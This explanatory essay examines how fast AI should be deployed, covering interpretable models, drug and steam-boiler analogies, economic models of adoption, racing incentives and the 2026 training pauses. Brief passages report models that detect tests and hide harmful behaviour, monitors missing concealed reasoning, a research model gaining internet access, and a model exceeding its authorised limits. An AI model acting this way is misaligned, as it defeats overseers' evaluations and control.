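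In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, Rudin argued that simple models are no less accurate than complex ones for tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, contrary to the usual objection. Her laboratory helped develop 2HELPS2B, a score that predicts seizures in critically ill patients. Neurologists give a patient points for features of the brain recording, add them up, and read the risk from a table. She says no black box built from the same data is more accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several universities held a competition to predict loan defaults. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation because they didn't think an accurate interpretable model was possible. Researchers later produced models for the same data that were as accurate as deep learning and small enough to fit on an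 index card.

One reason this can work is that nobody can predict such outcomes perfectly. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events that are not in the data, such as a later illness. A complex model can't predict those events either, so many different formulas, including some short ones, are about equally accurate.

Rudin proposes using a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life only when no equally accurate interpretable model can be built. She allows exceptions where a model is always right or where people can easily check its result. Much of her evidence comes from her own field of research, and a few successes can't establish that an interpretable model will always be as accurate as a black box. But her rule doesn't assume this, because it allows a black box when the interpretable model is less accurate.

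Epic's first sepsis tool was simple but proprietary, so it was a black box by Rudin's definition. If Epic had published the formula, a doctor might have noticed that it counted an order for antibiotics towards the prediction, and questioned whether the tool was detecting sepsis before doctors had started treating it.

Rudin's rule would keep opaque models out of decisions on bail and loans, which don't need them, but it can't make a chatbot or a coding agent interpretable. She accepts that vision, speech and language benefit from very complex models. A network called ProtoPNet partly solves the problem for images. It identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical examples of a species and adding up the similarities. Nobody has anything comparable for a general language model.

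### What wide use does to society

In 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at EPFL in Switzerland, published an editorial in *Science* about a "narrowing window to understand AI" (TechRadar, *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*). They worry that AI systems increasingly design other AI systems, that groups of agents may come to communicate in ways very unlike human language, and that AI can infer people's fears and insecurities from their behaviour online. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, they believe the greatest danger is that people understand less and less of the technology, rather than that it is becoming more powerful. They think this could threaten personal autonomy, democratic decisions and trust in institutions.

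The evidence for these trends is uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much their models contribute to research. The evidence on communication between agents includes the Hugging Face attack, in which much of what the agents wrote was readable, but there was too much of it for the investigators to read unaided. People may lose track of agents because of the volume of text long before the language becomes strange. It is much harder to establish whether AI's insight into people's fears changes what they buy, believe or vote for.

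Tests of a single model can't settle such questions, because the effects depend on who else uses it. A résumé-screening model gets the same test score whether one firm uses it or every firm does, but if every firm uses it, the same applicants could be turned away everywhere.

Researchers could learn more if companies introduced a system in some regions before others and let outsiders compare the results. They would still have to account for people in one region influencing people in another, and for effects that take years to appear. They would also need data that companies rarely share. Rudin complains that social media companies let very few academics study their platforms and have punished some who tried without permission. She thinks it is already clear that disinformation starts wars and causes depression in teenagers. Other researchers still dispute how much social media contributes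 to teenage depression, although teenagers have used it for well over a decade. AI, too, may be widely used long before researchers agree on its effects.

### Boilers and medicines

Failing to understand an AI system doesn't always lead to disaster. Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, calls the use of answers that nobody can explain "intellectual debt". He accepts that such answers can be useful, but warns that without an explanation it is hard to notice when a system is malfunctioning or someone is manipulating it. He also warns that the debt grows when several unexplained systems interact.

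Steam power shows how dangerous it can be to use a technology before understanding it well. Leveson compared it with computing in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994). In the first half of the nineteenth century, high-pressure engines transformed industry and transport, but their boilers frequently exploded. Engineers quickly learned about heat, the action of steam in the cylinder and the strength of materials, but they knew much less about how pressure built up in a boiler, how corrosion weakened it, and why it burst. By one official estimate, explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848.

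Engineers learned little from boiler accidents alone. Newspapers described the destruction at length but usually left out the boiler's construction, dimensions and working pressure, so mistaken theories about the causes survived. In the 1830s, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved some of these theories with experiments partly funded by the federal government. Congress did not require effective steamboat inspections until 1852.

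The history of medicine is more encouraging, because regulators can judge a drug without knowing how it works. Chemists developed aspirin in the late nineteenth century, but scientists did not work out how it acts until the late twentieth. Semafor describes a new generation of drugs found by searching huge data sets for patterns instead of starting from a theory of the disease. To test such drugs, doctors randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the drug.

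Knowing the mechanism is not enough either. Chemists used their knowledge of how aspirin works to design rofecoxib, a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### When a trial can replace an explanation

A trial is a reliable guide to how a product will perform later only if the product stays the same. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a boiler corrodes after it passes inspection, so it has to be inspected again. AI suppliers change their models, instructions and tools, sometimes without telling customers, so a hospital that tested a chatbot in the spring may be using a different one by autumn.

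A trial must also include the people and conditions of later use. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women, though its maker had not properly tested it in pregnancy, and thousands of babies were born with severe malformations. Testers can come close to a representative trial of a sepsis tool, because it has one task and a known group of patients, but they can't for a general chatbot.

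Gurnee and colleagues found that an AI model, unlike a drug, can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and that it may hide harmful behaviour when it does. A good test result might therefore hold only while the model believes it is being tested. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Mythos 5 did when it concluded that the real internet was staged.

Even a good trial misses rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case. Among a million people who take it, about 100 will be harmed. Aspirin had been on sale for some 80 years before studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. OpenAI similarly monitors all of its customers' use of the Astra model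 with tools. Such monitoring works best when failures are visible, and it will miss some if the monitors depend on reasoning that the model has learned not to show.

These conditions are realistic for a narrow tool that rarely changes and whose results somebody records, such as a sepsis alert or software that checks clinicians' notes. Doctors can use such a tool responsibly without fully understanding how it works. A general agent that its supplier updates every few months, and that may recognise when it is being tested, meets none of these conditions well. Testing such an agent can also harm outsiders, as Hugging Face discovered, whereas a drug trial mostly endangers people who have agreed to take part.

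Even partial knowledge of how such agents work would make trials of them more trustworthy. If "fictional" appears in the lens during a safety test, testers can discount a good result and design a more convincing test.

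## When faster deployment raises risk

When trials miss faults, users or researchers studying those users find them later. Whether a faster rollout makes these faults more harmful depends on how people discover them and what anyone can still do afterwards.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an AI system has a hidden fault that causes one use in 10,000 to fail. At first, people use the system a million times a month. Monthly use then doubles every 12 months in a slow rollout and every four months in a fast one. These figures are invented.

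If use starts at one unit a month and doubles every D months, total use after t months is

U(t) = (D / ln 2) × (2^(t/D) − 1)

Suppose an annual audit finds the fault after 12 months, however many people use the system. By then, total use equals 17.3 months at the initial rate in the slow rollout and 40.4 months in the fast one. The fault has spoiled about 1,730 uses in the slow rollout and 4,040 in the fast one.

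If users find the fault themselves after 17.3 million uses, the slow rollout reaches that number in 12 months and the fast one in eight. About 1,730 uses go wrong either way, so speed adds no harm before discovery.

Faster deployment does add harm after a fault is found if the repair is slow. Suppose engineers need three months to fix it and use keeps growing while they work. The slow rollout adds 6.6 million uses and the fast one 15.7 million, because use is already twice as high in the fast rollout when the fault is found. In total, the fault then spoils about 2,400 uses in the slow rollout and about 3,300 in the fast one.

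Speed also adds harm if people can't go back to what they used before. Suppose the audit finds a fault that nobody can repair, and a quarter of the users have given up their old alternative and are stuck with the system. At month 12, the slow rollout has two million uses a month and the fast one has eight million. The stuck users will suffer 50 failures a month in the slow rollout and 200 in the fast one, for as long as they remain stuck.

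In the annual-audit case, the fast rollout produces 2.3 times as many failures as the slow one, but also 2.3 times as many successes. If users can stop when they learn of the fault, limiting use is worthwhile only if one failure does more harm than about 10,000 successes do good. A failure that harmful is unlikely from a program that drafts emails, but quite possible from an agent that can delete a hospital's records.

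### Learning by waiting

Economists have built more complete models of the same problem. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy where each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a better one that might cause a disaster. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the new technology won't cause one. If the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, and a disaster would take ten years on average to arrive, ten years without one reduce the probability to about 8 percent.

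In this model, people learn at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so they learn only by waiting. If the disaster happens, sectors that have not switched to the technology are safe, but each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. The economists give the example of language models in secondary schools, which teachers might find impossible to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

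A sector should switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is how quickly it would arrive, and η is the chance of getting stuck. The square brackets contain a stuck sector's total losses, which are the old technology's output and the damage (δ) that the new one does beyond its benefits. Both losses last forever, so the formula discounts each at rate ρ less the growth rate of the technology involved (g_O or g_N).

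Suppose a new technology produces 20 percent more than the old one today, but would do damage worth twice its own output after a disaster. Sectors that adopt it have an even chance of getting stuck with it, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the old technology improves by 1 percent a year. If the new technology improves by 2 percent a year, a sector should switch to it once the probability of a disaster falls below about 6 percent, but if it improves by 4 percent a year, that threshold drops to 3 percent.

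Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A sector that waits a year loses only that year's extra output, whereas a sector that has adopted the technology and can't switch back suffers damage that grows with the technology's abilities. Faster improvement also widens the new technology's lead over the old one, which can favour earlier adoption at first, but after some point the reason for caution always outweighs this.

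Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should typically start slowly and speed up only when people are fairly sure no disaster is coming. Firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, may profit from AI that spreads false stories even if this is disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, a government can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

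This result supports the runaway-train argument, but only under strong assumptions. The damage has to exceed the benefits, grow with capability and be hard to undo, and people have to be able to learn about it without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the last assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for deliberate misuse, which researchers can try out themselves, but less plausible for faults like the one in Epic's sepsis tool, which outsiders measured by examining hospital patients' records.

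### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asks what happens if people can discover harm only by using AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that people can discover it without using AI, which Gans calls "lab learning."

His model has two periods. In the first, society chooses what share of possible uses to allow. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals that share, ranging from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption. Each unit of use brings a benefit, but if the technology is harmful, it also causes damage that exceeds the benefit.

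Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, and people value the second period at 90 percent of the first. Without learning, society should adopt the technology only if the probability of harm is below one third. With learning, the best level of adoption in the first period is as follows.

| Probability that the technology is harmful | If people can go back | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | full | full |
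| 30% | full | 59% |
| 35% | full | 46% |
| 40% | full | none |
| 50% | none | none |

At 40 percent, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But there is a 60 percent chance that the technology proves harmless, and people can then use it with confidence in the second period, which is worth 0.54 today. They accept the early loss as the price of finding out. If they can't go back, they would have to live with a harmful technology after discovering the harm, and the experiment is no longer worth it. (These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's model. Two of the formulas that his January 2024 draft derives from those payoffs contain algebraic mistakes.)

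Gans recommends full adoption when people can reverse it, but that recommendation depends on how he models discovery. In his model, releasing a product to 5 percent of users gives only a 5 percent chance of learning that it is harmful. Real pilots are usually much better at finding common faults. If a fault spoils one use in 10,000, then 30,000 uses will include three failures on average, and have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A company that examines those 30,000 uses before expanding could find the fault after a few failures. If it went straight to ten million uses and examined them later, there would be about 1,000 failures. But a pilot of 30,000 uses would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in ten million, so some learning has to come from wide use.

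Pilots can also suit the companies that buy AI. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. A firm that installs now benefits from only part of later progress, because it has built its data, controls and working routines around today's system. If that part is small, faster progress makes full installation less attractive than waiting, and a pilot is better than waiting if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot's cost. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and his model leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. The model suggests that some buyers will slow down when AI improves quickly, but their motive is to avoid buying too early, which gives them no reason to look for faults that hurt other people.

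### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

The model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm gains more than society if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad. The firm also learns things that the regulator doesn't, and the regulator can't know in advance what those will be.

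The policy they recommend works like this:

1. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows and what it expects to learn.
2. It forbids the firm to go beyond that level in the current period, and charges nothing for going up to it.
3. As use or time produces new evidence, the regulator works out the plan again and sets the limit for the next period.

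Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better guaranteed result when the firm's private information is as unhelpful as possible. The intuition is that the firm is keener on the technology than society is, so if even the firm chooses to stay below the limit, it probably has a good reason, such as an early sign of trouble, and its restraint benefits society. A tax or subsidy below the limit would distort that choice. They also show that, of the rules with this guarantee, the limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

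Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), explains why a tax alone can fail badly. Suppose the possible harm is rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic. Each month without a disaster makes the firm slightly more optimistic, which is enough for it to continue even though a regulator with the same beliefs would have stopped. A fixed limit prevents the firm from continuing until the disaster happens.

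The guarantee protects society from what the firm knows and conceals, but not from the regulator's mistaken beliefs. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the firm has scaled up. The number of customers would be a poor measure, since a supplier can add an agent to its chatbot without gaining any. And if the regulator learns nothing from use or from waiting, the limit can't change with the evidence. Gans likewise says a government that delays AI needs policies to ensure that the learning takes place.

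Slower scaling may also give people time to build defences. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a bad technology can become a good one as people develop laws, vaccines or safety methods. They assume this is harder once the technology is in wide use. In this version, the regulator has two reasons to wait, and the best policy is still a speed limit that changes with the evidence.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

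These models assume that slowing down reduces exposure to harm. But slowing down can increase exposure if the world is already in a dangerous period that it has to pass through.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of danger. (Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and not the Gans of the adoption model.) State hazard is the danger of operating a system of a given capability, per month of use. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Without any safety research, the cumulative hazard is

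H = sum over capability levels of (state hazard per month × months spent at that level) + sum of the step hazards

The probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard. Suppose a laboratory plans six advances, each with a step hazard of 0.01, and the state hazard is 0.005 a month throughout. If the advances take 12 months, H is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, and the probability is about 11 percent. If they take 24 months, the step hazards still total 0.06 but the state hazard adds up to 0.12, so H is 0.18 and the probability is about 16 percent. The slower schedule therefore makes a catastrophe more likely, unless the laboratory uses the extra time to make its systems safer and cuts H by more than a third.

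Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole and to risks that could end civilisation. They first consider a world in which the yearly risk depends only on the current level of technology. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress. If the risk does eventually fall, faster progress gets people through the dangerous period sooner, whereas stopping progress would keep the yearly risk at the same level forever. In one of their examples, a society facing a risk of 0.1 percent a year jumps ten years ahead, which raises its chance of long-term survival from about 65 to 65.7 percent.

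Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies will pay more for safety, so growth can lead to stricter policy sooner. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

Their result changes if the danger comes from the advances themselves. Suppose the hazard per month is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the monthly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the number of months, so total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed has no effect on total risk. Doubling the speed cuts total risk by 29 percent if ζ is 0.5 and raises it by 41 percent if ζ is 1.5. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, but it would be above 1 if faster progress left the same testers less time for each advance. The shrinking test periods at OpenAI are a sign of this.

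Speed can also be harmful if safety doesn't improve faster when technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while independent safety measures make it less so. When technology grows slowly, the safety measures keep ahead and total risk is finite, but faster growth outpaces them and makes a catastrophe certain. Courts, regulators and safety standards may well work this way, because they take years to change however quickly companies release new models.

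The paper is therefore weak support for deploying AI faster. Its main result concerns progress in every technology at once, including vaccines and other defences, whereas a company that rushes out an AI agent speeds up only one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies. They assume that governments respond to risk in the best possible way, and concede that their conclusion could reverse if governments do not.

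### A worked scenario with assumed risks

Gan also accounts for safety research. In his model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. Time spent gaining safety knowledge early lowers both state and step hazard in every later system.

Gan's numerical scenario covers the period between an AI that fully automates programming and one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. Gan then considers a policy in which the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety for a year before following the original path to stronger AI. By then its computing power has quadrupled,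 so that path takes an eighth of it instead of half. The rest goes to safety, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent.

Gan makes clear that neither figure is an estimate of the real risk. The 75 percent is an input, and the 8 percent depends on that input and on how much safety research achieves. He derives the effect of research from another of the group's judgments, that stricter regulation would cut the risk to about 40 percent. He treats that regulation as a year's pause and calculates that each month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard to achieve that cut. For the 8 percent result, he assumes that research is 0.69 times as productive as this. Gan also cites much lower starting estimates, from forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100 and from surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10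 percent.

The scenario is more useful for showing what the answer depends on. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power extends the 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. If the research works as well as Gan's calculation implies, slowing down is very valuable early but not late, because by then the laboratory is operating a dangerous system and has little further to go. An extra month of ordinary safety research stops being worthwhile just before month 16 of the full-speed path.

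These results may change if safety knowledge doesn't carry over well to stronger systems. When Gan assumes that half of it is lost and that research becomes three times as productive with better models, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month nine. His model also leaves out how many people use a system. State hazard depends on the system's capability and the laboratory's safety knowledge, so it is the same with a thousand users as with a billion. We can therefore learn something from the model about the pace of development, but very little about how quickly a company should add customers.

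### The case for learning by release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger systems and learning from how people use each one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued in February 2023 that a gradual transition to very capable AI is better than the sudden release of a very powerful system after years of secret work, because people, companies and governments can experience what the systems do, adapt to them and write suitable rules. He also thought that nobody can foresee every problem in a laboratory, so developers need a short cycle of releasing, observing and correcting.

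Altman also argued that if developers hold back while computing power accumulates, a later advance could be very abrupt, because they would have far more machines to use at once. Gan's model only partly supports this worry. A laboratory that pauses and then catches up using its larger supply of computing power spends less time at each dangerous level, so an early pause can reduce the total risk even if nobody learns anything during it. But Gan assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, the rapid catching up could make the pause harmful.

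An OpenAI update in April 2025 shows how releasing a system can help a developer find and fix its faults. The update made the model behind ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users noticed the change almost at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Many people had been exposed to the fault, but going back to the older version was simple.

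Release can also reveal behaviour that testing misses. Some models behave better when they detect a test, and they are less likely to do this with ordinary customers. But customers see only their own interactions with a system. They could not have discovered that Epic's tool was missing two thirds of sepsis cases, because a patient whose sepsis the tool missed gets no alert, just like a patient who doesn't need one.

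The attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap in the case for iterative deployment, because learning from release offers no protection during internal tests. OpenAI once justified the policy mainly by what it would learn after release, but its later pauses and its monitoring of Astra's users have added more control before and during release. This is consistent with Altman's 2023 statement that the company might change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted.

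Iterative deployment is also easy to confuse with fast deployment. Waymo's expansion was iterative but took many years. Engineers learn during the pauses between stages, when they examine what went wrong. A company that releases a stronger model every two or three months gets plenty of feedback, but much of it is about a model it has already replaced.

### What delay costs

Delaying a useful system leaves the people it would have helped worse off, and in medicine or transport some of them may die. Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of American driving, about 320 billion miles a year, and halve the death rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. A year's delay would then mean around 1,900 more deaths. The halving is an assumption, but Waymo's record on serious injuries makes it reasonable.

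The harm from delay is harder to establish in medicine. A clinic that waited a year for a tool like Penda's would have made more errors in the meantime, but perhaps with no measurable effect on its patients' health. Hospitals that waited for the second version of Epic's sepsis tool may have lost nothing. Delay does much more harm when a system works than when it doesn't, and without a trial nobody knows whether it works.

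Gan measures the loss from delay by the services that customers don't receive. Under the policy that leaves an 8 percent risk, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. If the regulator could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes in his main calculation, a different version of the policy would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent. Better evidence about whether safety research works would thus reduce the loss from delay. Gan doesn't count cures or other discoveries that delay might postpone.

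Those who favour speed often have such cures in mind. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in 100, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause more than eight billion. Counting only people now alive, the delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about one in 14,000. If AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, the reduction would have to be more than about one in 270.

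This arithmetic is easy to misuse, though it seems to favour delay heavily. Nobody can measure a change of one in 14,000 in the risk of an event that has never happened, and by Gan's accounting a delay without useful research could raise the risk. The calculation also leaves out ordinary harms, and it gives no reason to hold back a tool that reads X-rays, which has no plausible way of killing everyone.

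Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help them avoid. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares those dangers with the risk from AI far more able than people. On its assumptions, a year's delay would reduce the risk from such AI by about 1 percent and increase the risk of a natural catastrophe by 0.0001 percent. The paper also cites an estimate of one in 1,000 per century for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, or about 0.001 percent a year. The natural and nuclear risks are so small that delay would still lower the overall risk if it reduced the AI risk by a hundredth as much as the paper assumes, but delay would raise the overall risk if it did not reduce the AI risk at all.

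### When each side is right

Faster deployment is better if users notice failures quickly, each failure is small, engineers can repair it within days, and people can stop using the system. Most of what chatbots do for office workers meets these conditions. Faster deployment is also better if the system replaces something more dangerous and has already proved itself in similar settings, as Waymo's cars have in several cities.

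Slower deployment is better if failures stay hidden until somebody audits the records, as with a hospital alert that nobody has checked independently. It is also better if many users depend on the system before a fix is ready, as when an employer adopts a system and dismisses the only staff who could do the work without it. In such cases, extra use teaches people little, and each new user adds to the harm.

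Whether faster deployment of a coding agent raises risk can depend on whether the agent works on a copy of a database or on the live one. Its operator can often get most of the benefit of a slower rollout by restricting what the agent can change, without limiting how many people use it.

The dispute over the most capable AI models is mainly about whether extra time would make them safer. If safety research is productive and its results apply to stronger systems, those who want to slow down are right to want that, and to want it early. If the research achieves little, a slower pace mostly prolongs the danger, unless governments or other defenders use the time well. No one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so neither side can claim that theoretical models settle the question in its favour.

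For more ordinary risks, companies can measure how much use grows before they repair a fault. If finding and repairing a typical fault takes R months and use doubles every D months, use grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) before the repair arrives. With a three-month repair, that factor is 1.2 if use doubles yearly, 1.7 if it doubles every four months, and 8 if it doubles every month. In the last case, most of the people the fault could harm will have started using the system after someone first reported the fault.

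## Whether AI development can be slowed or steered

A train can be fast and still have a driver who could slow it down. People who call AI a runaway train are therefore claiming both that its development is fast and that nobody can readily stop it.

### Drift and the dilemma of control

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner traced the idea of machines escaping human control through novels, philosophy and social science. He distinguished two claims that people often confuse. One is that technology develops by its own logic while people merely serve it. The other is that society drifts into arrangements nobody chose, because people adopt each new device for some narrow reason and nobody considers where all these choices lead.

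Winner also used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their aims to suit their tools. A firm does this if it starts looking for the kind of applicant its screening software scores well. Technology can't be stopped if it really drives itself, but if people are drifting, they can stop, provided someone has the job of looking ahead and the power to act.

David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why control is hard even for people who are paying attention. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built their work and investments around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the most serious problem was road dust.

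Hospitals could easily have declined Epic's sepsis tool in 2018, when they had no independent evidence against it. Many were still using it years after such evidence appeared.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that pausing AI development made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models give researchers plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But a slowdown now costs far more than it would have in 2023, since AI companies have much larger revenues to protect and many more customers who depend on them.

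Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised people to prefer technologies whose faults they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep their options open while they learn. The economic models of adoption lead to much the same advice.

Technological determinism is the belief that a technology must develop in a particular way, whatever people want. History provides good evidence against it. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year. Many countries have banned cloning human babies. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023.

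These cases show that people can hold a technology back, but AI is harder to hold back in important ways. Few laboratories could do the DNA experiments in 1974, and nobody was making much money from them or from cloning babies. Germany could buy its electricity elsewhere. With AI, several large companies expect enormous profits from going first.

### Why companies race

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 10, and each can develop its next model carefully or rush it. If both choose the same speed, each gets 5. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each firm that rushes also adds a 10 percent chance of an accident that costs both firms 10, perhaps because customers lose trust in the whole industry. Subtracting the expected cost of accidents gives these payoffs:

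| | Firm B is careful | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **Firm A rushes** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Firm A gets more by rushing whether Firm B is careful (7 instead of 5) or also rushes (3 instead of 1). The same is true for Firm B, so both rush and get 3 each, although each would get 5 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to the public, and counting it would make rushing look even worse.

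If an accident cost each firm 40 instead of 10, a firm that rushed would still gain 3 in sales but would add 4 to its expected losses, so both firms would be careful without any agreement. Courts could have this effect by making companies pay for the harm they cause. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

Restraint can also last if the firms face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each firm is careful until it catches the other rushing, then always rushes. A firm that cheats gains 2 in the first round, then loses 2 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the round before, it gains nothing overall by cheating as long as δ is at least 0.5. If the other firm takes two rounds to notice, δ has to be at least 0.71. Restraint is therefore fragile when cheating is hard to see, or when firms believe that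 whoever wins the next round will win everything, and both conditions are plausible for AI.

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which good practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger TheZvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic thereby encourages its rivals to race towards both superintelligence and better practices, and that even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

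Anthropic has behaved much as the payoff table predicts. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

Later in the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down anyway.

| Month | Company | What it held back | For how long |
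|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

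*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in August after the attack on Hugging Face and moved resources to safety work. The company paused again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of the pause at 11 days. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

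OpenAI halted its most valuable work twice in two months, without a law or court order requiring it to. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can stop AI development even briefly. People could still decide whether to train, even though they had lost control of some of their agents.

However, the pauses had little effect on the industry's pace. In August the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He pointed out that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Without one, a company that slows down can fall behind its competitors.

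OpenAI seems to have lost its lead for a time. After it released GPT-6 Astra in September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat that model on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on an index that combines many tests, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI rolled out a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*), about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. The new model scored 62 on the index, against about 57 for the September model, 60 for Google's and 65 for Anthropic's. OpenAI also cut its input and output prices by a fifth.

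Shelving one model did not stop OpenAI from releasing a better one within two months. The delay may still have been worthwhile, because seven weeks could be enough to fix a particular fault.

If time horizons double every four months, an 11-day pause by every leading company would leave the best model's horizon about 6 percent shorter than it would otherwise have been, and a six-week delay would leave it about 21 percent shorter. A pause by one company has less effect, and may have none if a rival is already ahead.

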